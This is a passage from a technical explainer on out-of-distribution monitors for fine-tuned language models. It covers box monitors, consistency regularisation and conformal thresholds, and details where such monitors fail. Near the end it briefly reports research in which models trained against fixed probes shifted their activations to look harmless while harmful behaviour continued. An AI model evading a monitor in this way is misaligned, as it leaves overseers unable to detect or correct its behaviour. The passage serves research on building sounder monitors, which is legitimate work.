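Step 4 enlarges each box because a tight box can reject a simple rewording of a training question. Henzinger and colleagues scale all sides of a box by the same factor. Wu and colleagues instead move each side according to how much that feature varies within the cluster. They use one value of Δ for all boxes and choose it with held-out ID queries. If a feature has the same value throughout a cluster, its standard deviation is zero and its range never grows, so a query with any other value for that feature falls outside the box however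 large Δ is.

In the earlier example with six training queries, k-means found the groups {(0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1)} and {(9, 0), (10, 2), (11, 1)}. Their tight boxes are [0, 2] × [0, 2] and [9, 11] × [0, 2]. Each feature has a sample standard deviation of 1 within each group, so Δ = 0.5 enlarges the first box to [−0.5, 2.5] × [−0.5, 2.5] and the second to [8.5, 11.5] × [−0.5, 2.5].

| New query | Distance to nearest training query | Tight boxes | Enlarged boxes |
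|---|---|---|---|
| (2.3, 1.2) | 0.36 | Flagged | Accepted |
| (5.5, 1) | 3.5 | Flagged | Flagged |
| (2, 2) | 1 | Accepted | Accepted |

The query at (2.3, 1.2) is close to a training query, and enlarging the boxes corrects the false alarm. The monitor flags the query at (5.5, 1), in the gap, until Δ reaches 3.5. The query at (2, 2) is in an empty corner of the first box. No training query has high values for both features, but each of this query's values is within the range for that feature, so even the tight box accepts it.

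### The effect of dimension

A typical ID query can easily stay within the ranges of two features, but each added feature gives it another chance to fall outside. Suppose an ID query leaves each range 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it stays inside all d ranges is then 0.99^d. With 32 features, this is 72.5%, so the monitor flags 27.5% of ID queries. With 1,024 features, about as many as in the joined LoRA vector described earlier, it flags more than 99.99%.

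For a tight box, the 1% depends on the number of training queries in the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains n queries and a new one comes from the same distribution. Its value for a given feature is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the new highest or lowest with probability

2 / (n + 1)

This equals 1% when n is 199. If the features are independent, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% without enlarging the box would require about 1,250 queries per cluster for 32 features and about 40,000 for 1,024. Dividing the data into more clusters leaves fewer queries in each, so tight boxes reject more ID queries.

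Real features are correlated and tend to leave their ranges together, which makes the problem less severe. For the 1,904 sentences about robots, the formula predicts that a tight box will reject 33% of new sentences if the 384 features are independent, compared with a measured 26%. Casadio and colleagues also divided the sentences into 29 clusters of about 66 each. If the features were independent, boxes around these clusters would reject practically every new sentence, but the 29 boxes rejected 85%.

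Enlarging the boxes lowers the false-alarm rate but makes OOD queries harder to detect. If the features are independent and normally distributed, accepting 95% of ID queries requires bounds about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean with 32 features, and 4.1 with 1,024. A query that lies two standard deviations from the mean in every one of 1,024 features would pass, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 4,096 and those of ID queries would be close to 1,024. So a box monitor detects a query with one very unusual feature well but is bad at detecting queries with many slightly unusual features.

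### Correlated features and empty corners

A box also ignores how features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95, so they are usually both high or both low. A query two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below on the other is very unusual, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 160, compared with only 4.1 for a query two standard deviations above the mean on both. A box around a few hundred queries from this distribution would normally accept both, because a value two standard deviations from the mean is ordinary for each feature separately.

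Rotating the data before building the boxes can help. Casadio and colleagues aligned the axes with the directions in which their sentences varied most, which removes the correlations. They wanted boxes that contained no sentences from another class, such as "is that the same thing as a robot?", which does not ask about the chatbot. Excluding all such sentences in the training data took 29 boxes without rotation and four with it. Both sets also excluded every such sentence in the test data, but the rotated boxes accepted 37% of new sentences of the right kind, compared with 15% for the unrotated ones. A usable monitor would still need much larger boxes, since the rotated ones reject 63% of ID queries.

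A developer could also use a more flexible shape. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which add bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of features. In the six-point example, the first group's features add up to at most 3, so a tight octagon would reject the query at (2, 2), whose features add up to 4. But 1,024 features form more than half a million pairs, so an octagon would have to store about 2.1 million numbers for each cluster, compared with 2,048 for a box. On handwritten digits, octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes at four layers took two seconds, detected more novel images and raised fewer false alarms. *NLP Verification* (2024), which studies how to prove that text classifiers are robust, reports that polyhedra and other flexible shapes give tighter bounds in that field but take more computation, and that boxes remain the most common choice because they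 are simple.

Even when features are uncorrelated, most of a box's corners contain no training data. A box with d features has 2^d corners, so one with 40 features has about 1.1 trillion, and 60,000 training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) picked ten points in each of 1,000 corners far from any training data and passed them through the rest of a digit classifier. The classifier often assigned a high probability to one digit, although it had never processed anything similar.

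They then retrained the layers after the monitored one to give all ten digits equal probability at these points. This removed the false confidence and barely changed test accuracy, which went from 98.80% to 98.84%. The monitor stayed valid because the layers before it had not changed. These points were artificial, and real images may rarely produce them, but the researchers were able to alter some images so that their features fell into a chosen corner. One altered "1" was then classified as a "4". Doing the same with text would be harder, because a sentence can't change by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can.

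### Stray examples

One unusual training query can greatly extend a box. Suppose the tenancy question that was accidentally included in the medical data in the nearest-neighbour example has the feature vector (5, 1). K-means assigns it to the first group, whose tight box grows from [0, 2] × [0, 2] to [0, 5] × [0, 2]. The standard deviation of the first feature also rises from 1 to 2.16. With Δ = 0.5, the range for that feature now ends at 6.08, so the monitor accepts the query at (5.5, 1).

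The stray question moves the boundary outward by raising both the maximum and the standard deviation. The box then also includes the space between the stray question and the proper ones. A query at (3.5, 0) now passes, even though it is 1.8 units from both the stray question and the nearest proper one. A nearest-neighbour monitor with a low enough threshold would limit the error to queries close to the stray question.

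The developer could set the bounds at percentiles of each feature, such as the 1st and 99th, instead of the minimum and maximum. Stray examples would then affect the boxes less, but the boxes would no longer accept all the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor by Hashemi and colleagues that has a similar tradeoff. It sets each range at a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the mean, so a single example has less influence, and it raises an alarm only if more than a chosen number of features fall outside their ranges. The developer could also clean the data first. Henzinger and colleagues exclude misclassified images, which removes some stray examples, but there is no equally simple test for a language model that writes free-form answers.

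### Are boxes interpretable?

Wu and colleagues present their monitor as interpretable, and it is in the sense that an engineer can trace every flag to particular bounds. For example, the log might show that feature 17 was 3.1 when the nearest box allowed at most 2.5. But to explain the flag to a user, the engineer would need to know what feature 17 measures.

A box-shaped boundary on LoRA features may not measure anything in particular. A LoRA layer adds BAx to its output. For any invertible r × r matrix R, replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹ leaves that output unchanged, because R⁻¹ and R cancel. But the features the monitor reads change from Ax to RAx, so their individual values depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

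The monitor's decisions can depend on this choice too. In the six-point example, let R replace the two features with their sum and their difference (the second minus the first). The first group becomes (0, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1), and the query at (2, 2) becomes (4, 0). With Δ = 0.5, the range for the sum ends at 3.87, so the monitor flags the query it accepted before. Two adapters that give identical answers to every question can therefore have monitors that flag different queries. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

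Ordinary neurons don't have this freedom, but they are also hard to interpret one at a time. Cheng, Wu and colleagues used a standard method to highlight the parts of an image responsible for a neuron's highest and lowest activations. On a 20 km/h speed-limit sign, the two areas overlapped considerably, and they concluded that individual neurons are difficult to associate with individual visual features.

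Wu and colleagues suggest that future work could compress the features to a few dimensions so that users can see a model's scope on a chart. They propose principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The chart would leave out every other direction, so a query that is unusual only in one of those would appear to be within scope. To explain a flag, an engineer might do better to show the flagged question alongside some training questions from the nearest cluster.

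### Counting exceeded bounds

A yes-or-no test treats a query that barely exceeds one bound in the same way as one that exceeds 200. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, keep the boxes but replace the test with a score. Their simpler version counts the features that lie outside their range and takes the lowest count over the boxes:

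count(z) = min over boxes i of the number of features j with z_j < ℓ_ij or z_j > u_ij

The other version adds up how far the features lie outside:

distance(z) = min over boxes i of Σ_j max(ℓ_ij − z_j, 0, z_j − u_ij)

With the tight boxes of the six-point example, the queries at (2.3, 1.2) and (5.5, 1) both have a count of 1, but their distances are 0.3 and 3.5. The query at (2, 2) has a count and a distance of 0, so neither version detects queries in a box's empty corners.

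Counting how many features fall outside their ranges largely solves the problem of dimension. Suppose again that a monitor reads 1,024 independent features and that an ID query has a 1% chance of falling outside each feature's range. The query will fall outside about ten ranges on average, and a monitor that allows up to 16 violations will accept about 97% of ID queries. An OOD query with a 3% chance per feature will fall outside about 31 ranges on average, and the monitor will almost always flag it. The yes-or-no test would flag nearly every query of either kind. Hashemi and colleagues' monitor had already allowed a set number of violations, but it used a single range per feature instead of several boxes.

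Yahiaoui and colleagues also use fewer features for clustering than for building the boxes. Clustering gets harder as features are added because distances become less informative, but the boxes may benefit from more features. For their image classifiers, they cluster on the share of positions in an image at which each of the network's filters is active. They build the boxes from those shares, each filter's lowest and highest activations, and the features just before the output. A developer of a language-model monitor could similarly cluster on one layer and build boxes from many.

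Instead of k-means, they use complete linkage, which starts with every example in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose furthest members are closest together. This avoids long, thin clusters, which can leave much of a box empty if they lie at an angle to the axes. Complete linkage generally detected OOD images better than k-means. The number of clusters in each class is the square root of the number of training images, so a class with 5,000 images has 70 clusters with about 71 images each. By the formula above, a new image of that class would fall outside any given range about 2.8% of the time. With several hundred features, a yes-or-no test on such small clusters would raise too many false alarms, but a count of the out-of-range features can allow for them.

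The table gives the AUROC, averaged over several OOD datasets, for classifiers with a common convolutional design. The last column uses the counts for all classes, weighted by the classifier's probability for each, instead of only the count for the predicted class.

| ID images | OOD images | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Box count | Weighted box count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
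| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.842 | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.694 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.747 | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.619 | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.743 | 0.864 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
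| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.554 | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

The weighted count matched or beat the other four methods in every row except near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. But it needs class probabilities, which a model that writes free-form answers doesn't provide. The plain count's results are more relevant to such a model, though this method also uses the predicted class. It did well on far-OOD images but trailed the relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD ones for every dataset except CIFAR-10.

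Adding earlier layers had a similarly uneven effect. On CIFAR-100, using the last four groups of layers along with the final features raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.899 for far-OOD images but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.762 for near-OOD ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, which near-OOD images share with the training data.

The method remained fast. On CIFAR-100, clustering took 14 seconds and computing the bounds took less than a tenth of a second. Scoring the whole test set took 0.8 seconds, compared with four seconds to run the classifier.

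All these numbers come from image classifiers. The closest test to language models used two vision transformers, which share their general design. On these, the plain count detected near-OOD images better than the relative Mahalanobis distance (0.820 against 0.801 on one model and 0.813 against 0.783 on the other), but far-OOD images slightly worse. Trying the count on LoRA features would take little extra work because LoRA-BAM already stores the bounds. The monitor would only have to count every bound a query exceeds instead of stopping at the first.

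## Consistency regularisation: training paraphrases to stay close

A query's feature vector depends on its wording as well as its meaning. "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" and "Scurvy results from a lack of which vitamin?" have the same answer, but the model computes different activations for them. If only the first question is in the fine-tuning data, the second can fall just outside a tight boundary. With ordinary fine-tuning and Δ at 0.2, LoRA-BAM's boxes flagged 64.4% of paraphrased medical questions.

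Enlarging the boxes until most paraphrases pass would also let in more OOD queries, so Wu and colleagues change the features instead. They fine-tune the model with consistency regularisation, which penalises the distance between the features of each question and those of a paraphrase. This should keep rewordings inside a smaller box.

### The penalty

For each training question q with answer r, a second language model writes a paraphrase q′. Fine-tuning then minimises

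L = −log p(r | q) + λ ‖f(q) − f(q′)‖

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The second is the Euclidean distance between the LoRA feature vectors of the question and its paraphrase, and λ sets its weight. If the two vectors are (2, 1) and (2.3, 1.2), they are 0.36 apart, and with λ = 5 the penalty adds 1.8 to the loss. Because the distance isn't squared, the penalty pulls the two vectors together as strongly when they are close as when they are far apart.

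Consistency regularisation increases the compute needed for training, since the model has to process two texts for every example. The deployed monitor needs no more compute than before.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general form for consistency losses, the average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)), where τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same input x, f is an output or internal state of the model, and d measures disagreement. Many researchers choose the model's answer as f. *RoParQ* (2025), for instance, uses LoRA to train models to pick the same multiple-choice option for a question and its paraphrase. Matching answers wouldn't be enough for a feature-space monitor, because two distant feature vectors can both lead to the answer "B".

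A developer could also add the paraphrases to the training data. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) points out that this shows a classifier more wordings without requiring it to represent them similarly.

### The LoRA-BAM experiment

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained the first on medical exam questions with cross-entropy alone, and the second on a paraphrased version of the data with the added penalty and λ set to 5. They tested both copies on paraphrased medical questions and on 100 questions from each of five other subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions each monitor flagged. "95%" means they adjusted the monitor to accept 95% of a calibration set of ID questions.

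| Training | Monitor | ID paraphrases | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Boxes, Δ = 0.4 | 45.4 | 70 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 94 |
| Ordinary | Boxes, Δ = 1 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 55 | 54 |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis, 95% | 6 | 24 | 52 | 35 | 81 | 97 |
| Ordinary | Cosine to the mean, 95% | 5 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 67 | 96 |
| With penalty | Boxes, Δ = 1 | 40 | 90 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
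| With penalty | Boxes, 95% | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| With penalty | Mahalanobis, 95% | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |
| With penalty | Cosine to the mean, 95% | 9 | 17 | 41 | 26 | 97 | 81 |

With the penalty and a 95% acceptance rate, the boxes flagged 55% of anatomy questions and 91% of nutrition questions, compared with 25% and 35% for the Mahalanobis distance. The boxes also raised false alarms on fewer paraphrases, 3% compared with 7%. These results don't show whether a monitor for a medical model should flag anatomy questions.

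Samples of 100 have wide margins of error. A measured rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 64%, and a rate of 25% has one of about 18% to 34%. The leads on anatomy and nutrition are therefore too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The lead on biology (58% against 49%) could easily be chance, and law is nearly tied. Both monitors received the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise. The paper reports only totals, which rules out that comparison.

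None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used few random seeds, and their table doesn't show the spread. The amount of training data is also unclear. They label the fine-tuning set "100 Q-A" in the table, and if that is the number of training questions, the boxes were built from very few examples.

### Equal Δ does not mean equal strictness

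The penalty was meant to stop the monitor from rejecting paraphrases, but at Δ = 1 the boxes flagged 40% of ID paraphrases with the penalty and only 9% without it.

This is probably because Δ is measured in standard deviations. If training halves a feature's standard deviation within a cluster, the same Δ moves each side of the box only half as far. The penalty acts directly on training questions and their paraphrases, so it may shrink the training clusters more than the spread of new questions, which would leave more new questions outside the boxes.

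Wu and colleagues illustrate the penalty's contribution by how poorly the boxes perform without it, particularly at Δ = 1, where anatomy detection was 90% with the penalty and 22% without. But the monitor with the penalty also flagged four times as many legitimate questions at that setting. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar false-alarm rates on paraphrases: Δ = 1 for the penalised model (40%) and Δ = 0.4 for the ordinary model (45.4%). Anatomy detection is then 90% with the penalty and 70% without, and law detection is 98% and 86%. The penalised model still detects more in all five subjects, but by a smaller margin.

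The paper doesn't report the most obvious comparison, boxes on the ordinary model at 95% acceptance, but its other results put limits on it. Enlarging a box never makes it flag more queries. To cut false alarms from 9% to the penalised model's 3%, the ordinary model's boxes would need a Δ above 1, where they would flag at most 22% of anatomy questions, 34% of biology, 39% of nutrition, 55% of law and 54% of computer science. The penalised model's boxes exceeded all five limits, so the new training helped the boxes a lot.

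The same reasoning casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations, that the penalty limits how much the boxes have to grow. The boxes had to grow more when measured in standard deviations, since the penalised model still flagged 40% of paraphrases at Δ = 1. Its boxes may have been smaller in absolute terms, but Wu and colleagues don't report the final Δ or the box sizes.

### What caused the improvement

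On the ordinary model, the boxes at Δ = 1 flagged fewer OOD questions than the Mahalanobis distance in four of the five subjects, with more false alarms. This suggests that leaving out the gaps between clusters isn't the main reason the boxes did better on the regularised model.

The monitors also differed in their number of regions. The box monitor used several clusters, whereas the Mahalanobis and cosine monitors each used one centre for all the medical questions. The penalised model may therefore suit boxes in particular or any monitor with several regions, and we can't tell which without testing nearest neighbours or a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of several cluster centres.

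The second model differs from the first in its data as well as its loss. It was trained on paraphrases, so some of its gain may have come from training on more wordings. A third copy, trained on the same paraphrases with λ = 0, would separate the two effects. It would also matter whether the boxes were built around the paraphrases' vectors or only those of the original questions, because boxes built around paraphrases will accept more of them.

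The effect on the other monitors was mixed. Averaged over the five subjects, detection with the Mahalanobis distance fell from 57.8% to 56.4%, but it rose from 81% to 96% on law and fell from 97% to 77% on computer science. Detection with cosine similarity improved on every subject except computer science, where it fell from 96% to 81%.

The difference may arise partly because boxes depend on the choice of coordinates. If training had only mixed the features into more convenient coordinates, box detection could have improved while Mahalanobis detection stayed exactly the same in every subject. Mahalanobis detection changed substantially on law and computer science, so a change of coordinates can't be the full explanation, though it may be part of it. Either way, this penalty won't necessarily improve the monitor a developer already uses.

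### Reducing the penalty without bringing paraphrases closer

A model can lower the penalty without improving the monitor by shrinking all its features. Suppose training divides every feature by ten. The vectors (2, 1) and (2.3, 1.2) become (0.2, 0.1) and (0.23, 0.12), and the distance between them falls from 0.36 to 0.036, which cuts the penalty by 90%. The minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each feature also shrink tenfold, so a box that ran from −0.5 to 2.5 now runs from −0.05 to 0.25, and the monitor makes the same decisions as before.

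LoRA makes this shrinkage especially easy, because dividing A by ten and multiplying B by ten changes neither the model's answers nor the cross-entropy. No term in the loss penalises it, although the learning rate and length of training limit it.

Wu and colleagues don't report the length of the feature vectors, so we can't tell how much of this happened. They tried six values of λ from 0.1 to 10, and the boxes beat the other two monitors each time. The method may be robust to the choice of λ, or training may offset a heavier penalty by shrinking the features. Other consistency losses have been more sensitive to their weight. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise ambiguous questions, found that a weight of 1 beat a weight of 0 with all three seeds, but that large weights made results worse for some seeds.

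A simple check is to divide the average distance between paraphrases by the average distance between unrelated medical questions. If training shrinks all distances by the same factor, this ratio stays the same, so a fall in the ratio means that paraphrases have moved closer together relative to unrelated questions.

The developer can also choose a loss that shrinkage doesn't affect. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use a cosine distance. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, keep the Euclidean distance but fix one end of it. They pair a plain prompt with a version that adds a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and minimise

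‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h is an activation in the model during training and h₀ is the corresponding activation in the model before training. Since h₀ doesn't move, shrinking h only takes it further from the target.

Neither loss transfers directly to LoRA-BAM. Both match activations token by token over the text that the two prompts share, and a paraphrase may share very little with the original. Irpan and colleagues found that training diverged when they matched all positions, so they matched only the identical text at the end of each prompt. A monitor that averages over tokens avoids the need to align them, but the initial LoRA features are still a poor target to preserve because the matrix A starts out random.

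### Collapse

Shrinkage at least preserves the relative positions of the features. Collapse is worse because the model maps all questions to nearly the same vector. Every paraphrase is then close to its original, so the penalty is almost zero, but an OOD question may be just as close to that original.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports training a model with a loss that rewarded only giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. The model collapsed to giving one answer, such as "Yes", to everything. Adding a second loss term for the correct answer fixed this.

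LoRA-BAM's cross-entropy term plays the same role, but it protects the features less well than it protects the answers. Even if Ax became the same for every question, Wx would still differ, and the rest of the model could use it to answer. Because the monitor reads only Ax, its features could lose most of their information while the model kept answering medical questions reasonably well. The high detection rates in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggest that the features did not lose that much information there.

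*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) discusses the general problem for models that learn by predicting representations. A squared-error loss doesn't by itself keep the representations varied, so something else has to. The paper tracks variety with the effective rank,

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If 32 features vary equally in all directions, the effective rank is 32. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, it is close to 1. A developer could compute it on held-out medical questions before and after adding the penalty.

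### Losses that also push texts apart

Training for separation as well as closeness guards against collapse more directly. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) states that two paraphrases should have similar features and that a text with a different meaning should not. LoRA-BAM's penalty covers only the first requirement.

Pushing non-equivalent answers apart can matter a good deal. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained an encoder to compare a model's answers and estimate uncertainty. Before training, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.679. Training that only pulled equivalent answers together lowered it to 0.650. Also pushing away answers to other questions raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. The encoder learned less from answers to other questions because they could often be distinguished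 by topic alone. These easier examples might be more useful for an OOD monitor, whose features mainly need to distinguish topics.

For OOD detection itself, the best evidence comes from classifiers. Zhou and colleagues tested two losses that pull texts of the same class together and push different classes apart. Their supervised contrastive loss scales every vector to length 1, then raises a text's cosine similarity to others of its class relative to the rest of the batch. Their margin loss uses plain squared distances. For two texts of the same class it adds ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖², and for two texts of different classes it adds

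max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²)

so that the push stops once the texts are far enough apart. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch.

For the six training queries in the earlier example, the largest squared distance within each group is 5, so ξ = 5. The closest pair from different groups, (2, 1) and (9, 0), has a squared distance of 50, so the push is zero and the loss only tightens each group. The loss can also shrink the features, because ξ shrinks with them. But a classifier predicts directly from these features, so minimising the cross-entropy tends to keep the classes well apart.

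Chen and colleagues later tested both losses on their pairs of datasets. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa-large and took their OOD texts from other tasks.

| OOD texts | No extra loss | Contrastive loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Non-semantic shift (Chen and colleagues) | 80.95 | 82.57 | 51.68 |
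| Semantic shift (Chen and colleagues) | 33.89 | 38.15 | 37.57 |

The contrastive loss made detection worse in all three rows. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it stops separating the classes too early, because its gradient almost vanishes once they are moderately well separated. Its use of cosine similarity doesn't explain the result, since a margin loss with cosine distance still reached 3.0% on their test.

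On average, the margin loss cut FPR95 by 29 points under non-semantic shift and raised it by about 4 points under semantic shift. The effect varied widely between datasets. With short film reviews as the in-distribution data, FPR95 fell from 91.28% to 32.61%, but with Wikipedia comments it stayed at about 96%. Most of the increase under semantic shift came from a single dataset of requests to an assistant, where FPR95 rose from 1.06% to 11.07%.

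Semantic shift matters most for a medical model whose users ask about law in ordinary language. When Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of shift by holding out one class as OOD, the margin loss raised AUROC by only about one point on both datasets (from 0.755 to 0.766 and from 0.772 to 0.785). The loss didn't noticeably change the classifiers' accuracy on any of the four ID datasets.

A question-answering model has no classes, but the developer can treat each question and its paraphrases as a small class. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking claims against documents, pulling paraphrases together and pushing apart two claims about the same document when only one is supported.

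Pushing every medical question away from every other could backfire in an OOD monitor, because it spreads out the ID data, and a boundary around scattered data encloses more empty space. A margin only slightly larger than the usual distance between paraphrases would reduce the risk. I know of no test of this on LoRA features.

Combining consistency and contrastive losses doesn't always help either. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a consistency penalty to a classifier that already used contrastive training. On one dataset the share of consistent predictions went from 89.4% to 89.0%, which is within noise, and on another it fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The paper made its variants by swapping, deleting and repeating words, so some of them may not have been true paraphrases.

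### Paraphrases that change a dose or a negation

A language model can write a fluent paraphrase that changes the meaning of a question. It might turn "Is 5 mg of this drug safe in pregnancy?" into a question about 50 mg, or drop the "not" from "Which of these is not a symptom of measles?" The consistency penalty then trains the fine-tuned model to produce the same features for two questions with different answers.

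This would hardly affect the monitor, which should accept both versions of the pregnancy question because both are ordinary medical questions. But the model's answers would get worse. If Ax is the same for 5 mg and 50 mg, the adapter adds the same thing in both cases, and the model would have to tell the doses apart using Wx and its other layers. Wu and colleagues report only how often their monitors flag questions, not either model's accuracy on the medical questions, so their results wouldn't show such a loss.

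Even with perfect paraphrases, training might make the features too insensitive to changes in wording. In a question about dosage, replacing "patient" with "person" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "horse" takes the question outside the domain. A developer can test for this problem by checking that one-word edits that change the subject move the feature vector further than synonyms do.

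Filtering the paraphrases is the obvious precaution. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) keeps only those that a language model judges to have the same meaning, and reports that judges built on different models largely agreed. This is reassuring, but the judges could all miss the same changed number. Wu and colleagues describe no filter.

A developer could also use the altered questions in training, pushing the version with a changed dose away from the original so that the features have to record the number. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection* warns against simply choosing the most similar pairs with opposite labels for this purpose, because some are ambiguous or mislabelled. It filters the pairs by comparing their similarity with that of genuine paraphrases.

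### Training models to be easier to monitor

Consistency regularisation is one of several recent attempts to make a model easier to monitor by training it differently. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models so that their written reasoning reveals more about their final output. Studies that train on internal activations are closer to LoRA-BAM, and the main worry with this approach is that training will make the monitor that reads those activations unreliable.

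*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful or dishonest text as a training signal for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With fixed probes, the models' activations soon moved to the side the probes scored as harmless, but the harmful behaviour continued. Harmful behaviour fell when the researchers kept updating the probes during training, and a new probe trained afterwards could detect the property about as well as one trained on the original model.

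Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found much the same in models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, training through the probe's score badly damaged the original probe, but refitting it restored detection. In some vision experiments, a linear probe could no longer detect the information, which remained in how features varied together. A box monitor would miss such a signal because it checks each feature separately.

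LoRA-BAM is safer than a fixed probe because its penalty does not reward the model for hiding OOD queries, and because the developer builds the boxes only after training has finished. After each new round of fine-tuning, the developer has to run the training questions through the model again and build new boxes.

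## Setting the threshold, and what conformal methods guarantee

The developer has to set Δ for a box monitor or a threshold for a distance-based monitor, and usually chooses the value that accepts 95% of the calibration set. That set must not contain any queries used to fine-tune the model or fit the boundary.

### From a score to a decision

With 1,000 calibration queries, the developer computes an OOD score for each, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold just below the 50 highest. A box monitor gives only a yes or a no, but the smallest Δ at which some box contains the query can serve as its score:

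s(z) = min over boxes i of max over features j of max(ℓ_ij − z_j, 0, z_j − u_ij) / σ_ij

In the earlier six-query example, the query in the gap scores 3.5. Setting Δ at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores makes the boxes accept 95% of the calibration set.

The developer should then check the threshold on fresh ID queries. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor will flag about 10 of 200 fresh queries, though chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Thirty flags would suggest that the calibration queries differ from the fresh ones. If the developer moves the threshold in response, the fresh queries become calibration data, and the next check needs new queries.

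### Why the training queries can't set the threshold

Tight boxes contain every training query, so every training query scores 0, and a developer who calibrated on those queries would leave Δ at 0, which is far too strict. Even at Δ = 0.2, Wu and colleagues' boxes with the consistency penalty flagged 77% of paraphrased medical test questions. A nearest-neighbour monitor has a similar problem, because the stored vector nearest to a training query is the query's own.

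The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, though less obviously. The developer estimates the mean and covariance from the training queries, so the ellipse fits their chance variations as well as the general pattern. Suppose the developer has 10,000 training queries with 1,024 normally distributed features. Their squared distances average about 1,024, while those of new queries from the same distribution average about 1,141. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training queries would be about 1,094, and roughly 80% of new ID queries would exceed it. Fine-tuning can widen the gap, since the model has adjusted its weights to the training queries.

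### The conformal p-value

Conformal methods use held-out data to put a guarantee on the error rate of any score, however complicated the model behind it. For a new query with score s and a calibration set of n queries, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

Suppose the new query is ID and comes from the same source as the calibration queries. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The numerator of p is this rank, counted from the highest score, with the 1 counting the query itself. The probability that p is at most k/(n + 1) is therefore k/(n + 1). Ties can only make p larger, which lowers the false-alarm rate.

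With n = 99, a query that scores below exactly two calibration queries has p = 3/100 = 0.03. Flagging queries with p of 0.05 or less means flagging any that score above the fifth-highest calibration score, which an ID query does 5% of the time. Leaving out the extra 1 makes a small difference. If the developer sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that 94 of the 99 pass, the average false-alarm rate is 6%.

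The size of the calibration set also limits how small p can be. With fewer than 19 calibration queries, p never falls to 0.05, so the monitor never flags anything at that level.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration queries and a future ID query are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the probability of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, on average over calibration sets. This guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the features.

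However, a developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may have a false-alarm rate above or below the average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes this variation. If scores are continuous and the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n calibration scores, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For n = 99 and ℓ = 5, the mean is 5%, but the middle 90% of calibration sets give rates between 2% and 9%, and 44% of sets give a rate above 5%. For n = 999 and ℓ = 50, the middle 90% of sets give rates between 3.9% and 6.2%.

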